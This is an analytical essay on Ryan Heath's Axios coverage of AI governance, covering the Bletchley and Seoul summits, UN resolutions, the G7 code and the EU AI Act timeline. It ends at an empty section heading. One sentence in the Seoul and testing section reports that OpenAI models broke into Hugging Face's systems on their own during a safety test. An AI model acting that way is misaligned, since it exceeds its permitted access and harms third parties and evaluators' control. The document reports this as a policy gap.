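# Ryan Heath's Axios reporting on global AI policy and summits

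## Ryan Heath's career and how his Axios reporting worked

Ryan Heath is an Australian-Belgian journalist who covered technology for the US news outlet Axios in 2023 and 2024. He and Ina Fried co-wrote Axios AI+, a newsletter on artificial intelligence published almost every working day. During that period, governments and AI companies first tried to agree on rules for the most advanced systems. Heath's archive is now mainly useful as a running record of that attempt, including what officials, executives and researchers expected while the talks were under way.

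Heath's Axios reporting takes some care to use as a record because the stories are very short, colleagues wrote a good part of the newsletter, and he covered many topics besides regulation. His earlier career also matters because he spent years speaking for governments before reporting on them.

### From government spokesperson to reporter

Heath began writing for national newspapers in Australia in 1999, according to Chris Roush in *Axios hires Heath to cover global technology*, a notice on a media-news site. He then spent seven years as a speechwriter in the British civil service. In 2011 he joined the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. According to the OECD's speaker biography, *Ryan Heath*, he wrote speeches for the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, before becoming its spokesperson for digital issues. In that role he worked for Neelie Kroes, the Commission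 vice-president in charge of digital policy.

The European Commission's 2013 press release *Commission proposes major step forward for telecoms single market* lists Heath's Twitter handle as a contact for reporters. It sets out a package of proposed telecoms rules: no charges for incoming calls while travelling in the EU from July 2014, a ban on blocking or slowing internet content, and one authorisation for phone companies in place of 28. The European Parliament and the national governments could still change the proposal, but Kroes spoke as if the matter were closed, with the Commission saying "no to roaming premiums, yes to net neutrality". So Heath was helping to present an EU technology bill to the press ten years before the EU AI Act reached its final negotiations.

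He moved to Politico in 2015, the year the American politics publisher launched its European edition in Brussels. His Axios author page, *Ryan Heath*, dates his time at Politico from 2015 to 2023 and lists three newsletters: Brussels Playbook, Davos Playbook and Global Insider. He also hosted podcasts. Brussels Playbook is a morning briefing for people who work in and around the EU institutions, and Heath wrote it for about three years before Florian Eder took over in March 2018. In 2019 he moderated the first debate between candidates for Commission president in that year's EU election. He reported from Brussels until the middle of that year, according to another speaker biography, Concordia's *Ryan Heath* (2022).

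In his early years at Politico, Heath wrote mostly about institutions. The catalogue *Heath, Ryan* at European Sources Online includes articles on the fight in Brussels over who would run the Brexit negotiations, on little-known EU agencies and on a €26 million campaign by the EU to promote itself. He kept that interest when he turned to technology. The Benton Institute's *Ryan Heath* summarizes his 2020 article on cities that hoped to rival Silicon Valley, in which a prominent source was a diplomat, Canada's consul general in San Francisco. At Axios he again went to diplomats for technology news, using the US ambassador to the United Nations as his source for a story about American AI diplomacy there.

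Axios hired Heath in 2023 as its global technology correspondent. He left after slightly more than a year to become head of communications at Robin AI, Roush wrote in *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI*. Weber Shandwick's *Ryan Heath* gives him a bigger role at Robin AI, heading its expansion into the United States. Weber Shandwick is a public relations firm, and Heath now sits on its council of senior advisers. He also hosts *AI Leadership Lab*, a podcast in which he interviews executives and company founders about using AI in business. In April 2026 he was on the speakers' list of an AI conference, according to HumanX's *Ryan Heath*.

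In their later biographies of Heath, Weber Shandwick and HumanX credit him with having "created" the AI+ newsletter, while Axios calls him its co-author. The Axios wording is safer, since firms write such biographies to promote an adviser or a speaker, and the newsletters list several writers.

### What the archive covers

Heath covered AI policy for Axios for about a year. An early article was about the 4 May 2023 White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies. Heath discussed it alongside a gathering, a few blocks away, of the officials leading the Biden administration's antitrust cases. According to the Benton Institute's digest, he judged that the industry had so far outrun its regulators on both antitrust and AI, but that with AI "the race is still young".

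The latest story on Heath's Axios author page is dated 2 May 2024, and the latest newsletter is dated 10 May 2024. The page shows a newsletter for each of the five days from 6 to 10 May, which suggests a daily pace. The last story's headline begins with "Exclusive", which in journalism means that a source gave the material to one outlet first. Readers get the news early, and the source can choose when it comes out and who reports it. Both effects matter in later parts of Heath's archive, where companies and officials supplied much of the news.

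Heath was a general technology correspondent who knew Brussels well, rather than a specialist in AI governance. His summit and AI Act stories were only part of his work. Paydesk's *Ryan Heath*, a profile on a site where editors hire freelance journalists, includes articles about AI and fentanyl smuggling, assistive technology for disabled people, and distrust of AI at work. The Benton Institute's selection leans further towards policy, reflecting its interests, but also includes his articles on newsroom rules for AI, Apple's quarrel with other technology companies over its European app store, and an experiment in which more than 750 consultants worked with and without an AI model.

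### How Axios builds a story

An issue of AI+ took about four minutes to read, and Axios printed the word count at the top. The issue of 16 November 2023 had 1,206 words, with three main stories, a list of links and a curious item at the end. Each main story consisted of short paragraphs and bullet points under standard labels. "Why it matters" introduced the reason to care, "The big picture" the context, and "Yes, but" an objection.

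The lead story of that issue is a good example, though Heath only introduced the issue and his colleague Megan Morrone wrote the story. The headline is "More data makes AI less safe". In the first sentence, Morrone reports that Common Sense Media, an organisation that helps parents choose media for children, had rated ten popular AI products for privacy, ethical use, transparency, safety and impact, and had found that products trained on more data were likely to be less safe. Under "Why it matters", she points out that Google and OpenAI were racing to build bigger models on more data. She lists the scores under "What they found". Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT each got three stars out of five, with privacy scores of 75% and 48%. Kyron Learning, a mathematics tutor for fourth graders, got five stars. Quotations follow under "What they're saying", and near the end, under "Yes, but", Morrone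 adds that much depends on how people and businesses use the tools.

A hurried reader can learn the claim and why it matters in seconds from the headline and the "Why it matters" paragraph, but here the claim is stronger than the evidence. Ten products make a small sample. More seriously, Tracy Pizzo Frey, who led the ratings, told Axios that Kyron, the best-rated product, does not use generative AI at all but retrieves videos that teachers have made. Kyron therefore differs from the worst products in kind as well as in the amount of training data, and the comparison cannot show which difference explains the ratings. Morrone does report how Kyron works, but well below the headline and among the quotations, while the "Yes, but" raises a milder point. She also does not explain how the reviewers turned their criteria into stars.

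Axios writers can fit in an explanation of methods when they want to. In the same issue, Margaret Talev's story about a survey of computer scientists ends with a "How it works" paragraph that gives the number of respondents (216 professors), the number of university programmes they came from (67) and the dates of the survey. These details let a reader begin to judge the percentages.

In coverage of legislation, the format works best for dates and positions. Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023) says under "Why it matters" that companies and governments would have to wait until early February 2024 for a final text, and that some parts might not apply until 2027. Under the next label, it lists four large countries, Germany, France, Italy and Poland, that were raising demands at a debriefing on the deal. These details were useful to someone planning ahead in December 2023. Definitions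 and exemptions often decide whom a law binds, but they are harder to fit into a few bullet points, so readers need the official text for those.

This format is Axios's house style, which it calls "Smart Brevity". Mike Allen's *Single-payer shock poll* (2026), an October 2026 issue of another Axios newsletter, still had a word count, a "Why it matters" label and credits to colleagues. The labels, and the confident tone that goes with them, therefore shouldn't be read as Heath's personal style.

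### Which items are his

Several people wrote AI+, so the name at the top of an issue is weak evidence of who wrote each item. A byline for Heath, a credit such as "Ryan Heath reports" inside an item, or a first-person introduction that is plainly his is good evidence that he wrote that part. The introduction doesn't show that he wrote a later story that Axios credits to someone else.

The issue of 16 November 2023 shows why the distinction is necessary. It opens "Hi, it's Ryan", with Heath just arrived in London from a technology conference in Lisbon, but he wrote none of the first three stories. Morrone wrote the first, on safety ratings, and Talev wrote the second, on a survey. The third, on Microsoft's new chips, is credited "Ina reports", meaning Fried. Anyone who relied on the greeting to cite the first two stories would wrongly credit them to Heath.

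Heath's part in his *Axios AI+* issue of 9 November 2023 is larger but still easy to overstate. He greets the reader from San Francisco, where Axios had just held a conference. Scott Rosenberg wrote the lead story about the conference, which quotes Tom Siebel, the head of the software company C3.ai. Siebel told Heath in an interview that he saw no reason to assume that OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook or Google would win the AI contest. Rosenberg chose the quotation and wrote the argument around it. Elsewhere in the newsletters, people "told Axios" something, and readers can't tell who interviewed them unless the item has a credit.

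Heath ran Axios' 18 December 2023 issue while Fried was on holiday. Its lead story, "AI's road to reality", describes a middle way between fear of losing control of AI and full-speed adoption. The Benton Institute lists the article under Heath's name, so the attribution is fairly secure. The "Training data" section is an unsigned list of links to news from Axios and other outlets. Heath may have chosen the items, but they are weak evidence for any claim about his reporting.

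The sign-up notice at the bottom of the archived November 2023 issues lists Fried, Madison Mills, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi as the newsletter's writers but omits Heath, who introduced both issues. The credits inside the items are more reliable.

### The terms and the calendar

Four terms recur throughout the reporting of this period.

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, powered both ChatGPT and GitHub's assistant for programmers. EU law calls the foundation models it regulates general-purpose AI models. The term was contentious because some AI start-ups lobbied against regulating foundation models, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *Progress on the EU AI Act*.

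Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change from year to year. Shortly before the first AI summit, Olivia O'Sullivan (2023) explained in *AI Safety Summit* that the term reflects a worry that the most powerful systems could pose risks that are hard to foresee.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, discussion of AI governance moved sharply towards existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributes this shift partly to the influence of American technology companies, whose executives were increasingly involved in the talks. It calls their involvement a benefit, arguing that rules would be unlikely to work without the companies' support.

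Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. Much of the argument at the summits was about who should do the checking and whether a company had to wait for the result.

Britain announced in June 2023 that it would hold an AI safety summit. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) describes complaints from some critics that the summit added one more process to a crowded field. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a national AI Safety Institute, and four days later President Biden signed an executive order on AI. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing from the law firm Cooley,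 summarises the declaration. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 8 December. The second summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, eleven days after the last newsletter on Heath's author page.

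## Reports from summits and international bodies

On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit opened, Heath wrote that any effective global governance of AI would need constructive dialogue with China, and that Vice President Kamala Harris now had the job of starting that dialogue at the summit. This two-sentence preview appeared in the lead item of Axios' *AI+* (2023), which was mostly about the US executive order. It makes reporting on what China agreed to a fair test of the coverage that followed, and Axios' main report on the outcome gives the wrong impression of what China agreed to.

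### What Axios reported from Bletchley Park

Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* appeared on 3 November, the day after the summit closed. The archived copy has no byline, so citing Axios is safer than citing Heath, though he may well have written the story.

Axios reported that 27 governments, "including those in the European Union", had agreed to test AI models for safety before and after release. Britain had brought together the United States, China, India, Japan and EU countries to create a baseline for future action and to test models at its new AI Safety Institute in London. The countries had also agreed to work together against "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most powerful models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had joined the agreement, which Axios correctly called non-binding.

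Under "Why it matters", Axios said the winners were Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others who had warned that AI could threaten human existence while building some of the best-known AI products.

Further down, Axios reported that nobody had made clear which models the governments would test, or when. The US executive order contained more concrete measures, which Axios counted as a win for people more worried about AI's immediate harms. Executives at medium-sized technology companies complained that they could not take part because only companies with the largest models had invitations. Civil society groups and trade unions asked governments to address well-established harms to people's rights and daily lives first. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group, was one of three civil society representatives taking part. She praised the testing commitments but warned of "further entrenching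 the dominance of a handful of private actors".

### The declaration and the testing statement

Governments made two agreements at Bletchley Park, on different days and with different members. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists all the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) has the much shorter list for the testing agreement.

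| | Bletchley Declaration | Statement on safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| China and India | Both joined | Neither joined |
| Companies | None | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |
| Subject | The risks of frontier AI and the need for joint research | Testing the next generation of models before and after release |

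The Axios story merges the two agreements. Its phrase about catastrophic harm comes from the declaration, while the testing and the companies come from the next day's statement. Its figure of 27 governments matches neither agreement. The figure may come from a count of the declaration's supporters, since TechFinitive's *Governments vow to safety test AI. Now for the tricky bit* lists them as 27 attending governments and the EU, which is correct if the British hosts are excluded.

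The mistake matters most for China, because Axios' readers would reasonably have concluded that Beijing had agreed to a testing scheme run from London. A Chinese vice minister attended the first day, and China signed the declaration, which described the risks. But China was absent on the second day and did not join the testing agreement, according to a Reuters report on the Philippine news site Rappler. That agreement was the only arrangement for checking models, so the answer to Heath's question about dialogue with China was mixed.

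The UK government's press release closing the summit, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, made the confusion more likely. It opens with "countries and companies developing frontier AI" agreeing on a plan, but does not list the countries. TechFinitive told its readers that the government had not specified which governments were involved. But the statement itself, published the same day, listed them, and other reporters on the same deadline distinguished between the agreements. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that the testing deal was between like-minded governments and companies, and that binding regulation had not been among the summit's goals.

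Axios also overstated the London institute's role. Under the testing statement, each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in its country, under its own laws. For most of the companies on the list, that meant the United States. Governments would share results with countries where a model was due for release, if they could do so safely. Britain would build an institute able to test the next generation of models, and would help other countries do the same. Axios did have some basis for its version, however. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that companies at the summit also promised to work with the British institute so that it could test their models before release.

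Some countries made firmer promises than others. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". In statements of support collected by Britain, Singapore agreed to build testing tools jointly with the new institute, while Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of it and would explore possible cooperation. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said, "Voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability."

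### Whether Musk and Altman won

Axios offered little evidence for its choice of winners, though the official record gives some support for it. According to the UK government, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Musk and Altman had publicly described similar dangers. Musk's company, xAI, was among the backers of the testing statement, and he spoke publicly with Sunak on the evening of 2 November.

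The people warning of existential risk mostly won on the agenda rather than on policy. Participants discussed several stronger measures, but left them all out of the final agreement and put them off to later summits. One was a rule that a model counts as dangerous until its developer proves it safe, with "gates" to pass before release. Another was government testing during training, well before a model is finished. Several people also argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law. Their opponents had some success too, since many participants wanted governments to tackle bias, disinformation and other present harms at the same time.

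Analysts in Washington read the summit much as Axios did. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, judged that the summit had brought long-term risks to the front of the discussion on AI safety and was a substantive contribution to global AI governance. British officials had deliberately limited the scope to foundation models at the research frontier, which largely explains the complaints from civil society groups and smaller companies.

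TIME was more careful than Axios about the result. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, described "limited, but meaningful, progress" and noted that Sunak gave few details when he announced early government access to AI companies' systems. Axios raised the same doubt, but under a headline that said leaders "commit" to testing. AISI's *First AI Safety Summit*, the British institute's page on the event, makes a smaller claim than that headline, saying that leaders and companies agreed on "the importance of testing".

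### Testing "requirements"

By the following Monday, Axios was describing the promise in even firmer terms. Heath opened the 6 November issue of Axios' *AI+* (2023), which has an item on Grok, the chatbot xAI had just launched. Axios wrote that because xAI described Grok as a frontier model, the chatbot would be subject to "new AI testing requirements" from both the White House and the summit.

The summit imposed no requirements. Grok's developer had supported a voluntary statement, and no government could punish it for failing to follow through. The sentence's claim about the White House is also doubtful. Heath had explained five days earlier that the order's testing rules applied only to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that experts expected to exclude nearly every AI service then available. A company's use of the word "frontier" did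 not affect whether the rules applied. The item is unsigned apart from a remark by Ina Fried, so the error can be attributed only to the newsletter, not to Heath.

On the same day Axios (2023) ran a longer follow-up for its paying policy readers. It too has no byline, but the text suggests a colleague wrote it, since it says an Adobe executive, Dana Rao, "told Ashley" what companies needed. The follow-up makes the earlier mistake in reverse, listing OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta as signatories of the "international declaration", which only governments joined. Most of the enthusiasm came from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety. He was moved to see the United States and China "standing side by side on the stage" and thought a race to the top on safety had begun.

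Rao's objection has held up better. He argued that companies could not prepare for rules if they did not know what counted as a foundation model, because they could not tell whether a law covered them. He considered it easy by comparison to say that people should not be able to build nuclear bombs in their living rooms.

Only one judgement on Bletchley is certainly Heath's. Six weeks after the summit, in a story about the United Nations, he wrote that Britain had won commitments from governments and companies on testing the most powerful systems before deployment. This is accurate, but Heath left out that the commitments were voluntary and that China had not made them, although much of his story was about whether China would support the next agreement.

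### Two scoops from the United Nations

Heath's best international reporting was about the UN. Axios' *Scoop* (2023), published on 13 December, revealed that the United States had circulated a draft General Assembly resolution on AI that day. Just Security's *National Security at the United Nations This Week (Dec. 11-Dec. 15)* names Heath as the story's author. He obtained the draft and interviewed the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, who called winning over all 193 member countries a "crazily ambitious" goal.

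American diplomats wanted the UN to affirm that its Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights apply to AI. Under their draft, governments would also promote the use of AI to fight hunger and support clean energy and education, let outsiders report safety flaws in AI systems, and offer a human decision-maker to people harmed by an AI system. Heath explained that Washington had chosen the General Assembly over the smaller Security Council because it wanted countries beyond the major powers to take part. He also noted that the timing was awkward because the United States had been one of only ten countries to vote against a ceasefire in Gaza the day before, while 153 voted in favour.

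He was less careful about legal force. He wrote that governments "would be bound" to support the draft's model of governance, although General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Just Security, whose readers follow international law, repeated the claim that "the resolution binds governments". The mistake is the same as "requirements" in the Grok item, but this time it is in Heath's own copy.

Heath corrected this in March, when he reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2024) that China had agreed to co-sponsor the resolution, which would not be legally binding. Axios' *AI+* (2024) credits the story to him with the words "Ryan reports". Thomas-Greenfield had been lobbying China since December, and American diplomats had accepted comments from 120 countries. They had added passages on threats to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband at the request of developing countries.

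Heath correctly predicted that the resolution would pass by a large margin, with more than 100 co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 21 March 2024, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported 123 co-sponsors, including China.

Heath called the resolution the first major effort to engage countries of the Global South, after initiatives that the most powerful nations had led or kept to themselves. That claim needs more caution because it overlooks an earlier recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. British officials' summary of Bletchley described that recommendation as having the broadest international applicability of any such text. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had also joined the Bletchley Declaration.

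Heath also saw China's support as a hint of further cooperation on AI safety and a win for US diplomats, who were his main sources for both stories. Neither story quotes a Chinese official. Within five weeks, Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported on a confidential US paper that questioned whether the UN needed any new institutions for AI. The US could want the UN to endorse principles without wanting it to run anything, but someone who read only Heath's stories would not have expected these doubts.

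Heath mentioned the UN's advisory body on AI only in passing. The secretary-general, António Guterres, set it up in October 2023 for twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* lists 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity. Heath gave the number as 37 and singled out Mira Murati of OpenAI. He expected a report by the end of 2023, but the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in 2024.

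The UN has since built on that work by creating a scientific panel on AI and launching an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. It launched the dialogue despite American objections, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes. Guterres told the panel's members that they were in "a race against time", according to Global Issues' *'The world is looking to you for clarity'* (2026).

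### The G7 code of conduct

No known report by Heath covers the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, though his March 2024 story mentions the G7 as one of the clubs where powerful countries had discussed AI. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency (Government of Japan, 2024). On 30 October its leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, in a statement that the G7 Research Group has archived.

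This gap in his coverage matters because the code has stayed in use longer than most promises made that autumn. The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to monitor how companies apply it, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The first company reports came out in April 2025. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Washington research group CAIDP, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school among the participants. Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI, which had all backed testing at Bletchley, are not on the list. The G7 then lost interest, at least for a time. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the 2025 summit mostly left out the governance of leading AI models.

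### Seoul, and the testing promise by 2026

Axios had told readers to expect further summits in South Korea in April 2024 and in France that November, but both were delayed. The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, after the last item on Heath's Axios author page, and he has no known byline on a story about it.

In Seoul, Google, Amazon, Samsung and other companies went further than companies had at Bletchley, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the pledge was not legally binding and that nobody had defined the thresholds. Governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, the Associated Press reported in a story on SecurityWeek. In a text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they welcomed institutes that carry out research, testing "and/or" the drafting of guidance,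 so a country could take part without doing any testing.

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Neither host kept the word "safety" in the title. The British and American AI safety institutes also dropped the word from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The commerce secretary had announced the American institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. A former official told the legal site Lawfare that it started work in February 2024 and that its mandate included testing before release. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

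CAISI kept testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026 it was expanding its agreements with AI companies, though many people had expected it to drop safety work in favour of speeding up AI. The core of the 2 November 2023 statement, that governments should examine frontier models before their public release, has therefore survived changes of government in London and Washington, which few would have predicted from its vague text.

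Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of new models and the soaring cost of computing power, while the models' abilities get harder to measure. A week before that story, OpenAI's models had acted on their own to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. At Bletchley, governments and companies had planned for tests before and after release, but had made no provision for harm that a model might do during a test.

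## Reports on the EU AI Act and the US executive order

The testing promises made at Bletchley Park were voluntary, but Heath also covered attempts in Brussels and Washington to impose legal duties on AI developers. His stories on the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order contain several forecasts that can now be checked. He judged the politics well and was roughly right about the dates, but he wrote very little about the dispute over foundation models that nearly stopped the European law from passing.

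### The dispute over foundation models

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that mainly regulated how people used AI, not the underlying models. The proposal banned a few uses and set strict rules for high-risk ones. The developer of a general model only had to cooperate with any company that turned it into a high-risk product.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the EU, agreed their position on the AI Act in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the eventual deal, explains that the governments extended some duties to general-purpose AI, but only for high-risk uses. A developer could avoid these duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms.

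Under the AI Act text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, developers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

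The case for such duties is that they fall on few developers and help everyone who builds on their models. European companies replied that the rules would drive innovative AI firms away. That argument seems to have persuaded some governments, especially those with promising domestic AI companies, according to a November 2023 newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* reported that Germany, France and Italy turned against any regulation of foundation models at a meeting of one of the Council's technical committees on 9 November 2023. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law itself, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations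 on AI* reported. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The AI Act is coming*, describes their preference as "mandatory self-regulation".

Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Time was short because the Parliament would soon break up for the 2024 elections.

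The 8 December deal adopted the idea of tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Hogan Lovells expected open-source models to be exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

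The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Negotiators had discussed figures from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission can change the threshold. It may need to, because smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones in 2023, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the risky models over time.

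France, Germany and Italy therefore failed to prevent binding duties, but they did keep a role for codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply.

### What Heath wrote before and after the deal

On 15 June, the day after the Parliament's vote, Axios's Login newsletter ran an item on the start of the final negotiations (Axios, 2023). Heath introduced the newsletter and probably wrote the item, which is unsigned. It quotes Eva Maydell, a member of the Parliament, speaking "from inside the negotiating room", where officials had stayed until nearly midnight. She said quality was as important as speed.

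The item contains three forecasts: the talks would take months, the law would not take effect until 2025, and diplomats would insist on national security exemptions from the bans on facial recognition and similar tools. The first and third were right. In December, governments led by France won exemptions for military and defence uses, and police kept the right to use facial recognition for a handful of purposes.

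Heath is not known to have written a story about the November deadlock. CSET warned in its 16 November newsletter that the whole law could fail. Heath introduced that day's issue of AI+, but none of its three main stories was about the deadlock.

Heath's story on the deal, *There's a big catch in the EU's landmark new AI law*, appeared in Axios on 11 December 2023. The archived copy has no byline, but his colleague Ashley Gold, in an Axios column, credits him with reporting that the law would not come into force until 2025, which was the "catch" in the title. Until then, Heath wrote, the EU was "stuck in a legal void", with officials urging companies to follow the rules voluntarily and no penalties for those that refused.

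The voluntary phase did happen. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes an AI Pact, launched by the Commission, that invites companies to comply early. But "legal void" was too strong. The June item had reported that Ireland's data protection regulator had forced Google to delay its chatbot Bard in the EU, and that French, Italian and Spanish regulators were investigating ChatGPT. All of them were using existing privacy law. The catch was also not new to readers, who had seen the 2025 date in June and again on 1 November.

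The story's account of the negotiations is a bigger problem because it barely covers the dispute over foundation models, which had blocked the talks for weeks. Heath gave these models one sentence, on summaries of training data, and did not mention the tiers, the computing threshold or the joint paper from France, Germany and Italy. Gold's column for Axios touched on the dispute, quoting a technology lobbyist who complained that a "two-tier approach to foundation models" would create legal uncertainty. Heath called the conflict between governments seeking security exemptions and parliamentarians defending civil liberties "the main dividing line". That conflict was real, and an EU official told Gold that governments' demands had shaped the rules on biometric surveillance.

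### "EU's neverending AI Act"

Heath's next item on the law, in the 18 December issue of Axios AI+, is much better. He had called the rules "finalized" on 11 December, but now explained that they weren't. Germany, France, Italy and Poland were refusing to sign off until they saw a final text. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the deal merely a "step" and promised to keep negotiating on behalf of innovators and national security.

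Heath's years at the Commission seem to help here. He treated Barrot's remark, which a reporter new to Brussels might have taken for a crisis, as a normal, if awkward, part of a negotiation among 27 countries, and quoted Maydell's view that there was no need to panic. EU negotiators announce a political agreement when they have settled the main points, often before anyone has written out the full text, and the Parliament and the governments must still approve the result. Heath wrote that the last stage drags on because politicians sometimes announce incomplete deals for the sake of the announcement, and because translators need weeks to produce legally precise versions in 24 languages.

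Heath could have said more about how much power the four governments had. Four or more countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law of this kind, and these four have more than half. He could also have mentioned that three of them had led the fight over foundation models a month earlier, which would have helped readers understand what Barrot meant by "innovators".

All 27 governments gave the law preliminary approval in February 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024), so Heath's forecast of a final text in early February was about right. The Parliament approved the law on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, according to Meyer's *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* (2024).

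### The timetable against the record

Maydell also told Heath that the law's bans would apply 6 months after its final approval, its rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring after 24 months, and its rules for already heavily regulated fields, such as medical technology and transport, after 36.

The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, so Heath's repeated forecast that the law would not be in force until 2025 was wrong if taken literally. But an EU law can enter into force well before companies have to obey it, and the AI Act's first bans did not apply until February 2025. EU institutions blur the same distinction. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from 2026, describes high-risk rules as due to "enter into force" in August 2026, two years after the law itself did.

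The table compares Maydell's delays with the current dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Delay in Heath's item | Date this implied | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 6 months | February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | Not mentioned | None | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
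| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 24 months | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 36 months | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Maydell's figures matched the law the EU adopted. In 2026, the EU amended the Act and delayed the two later dates, giving high-risk uses 40 months instead of 24 and regulated products 48 instead of 36. The item had warned that some parts might not apply until 2027, but some will now apply later than that.

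Technical standards were one of the main reasons. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Some countries were also slow to set up national authorities. Heath had explained why a text takes so long to finish, but he did not mention the standards that companies would need afterwards.

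The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original high-risk deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of changes to the Act. The amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

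Heath's item gives no date for the rules on foundation models, the subject of the autumn's hardest argument. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, and the amendment did not postpone them. A year later the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit in charge had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models and was pointing developers to a code of practice. Much of the practical guidance therefore comes from a code, as France, Germany and Italy had wanted, although it is now backed by fines.

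### Biden's executive order

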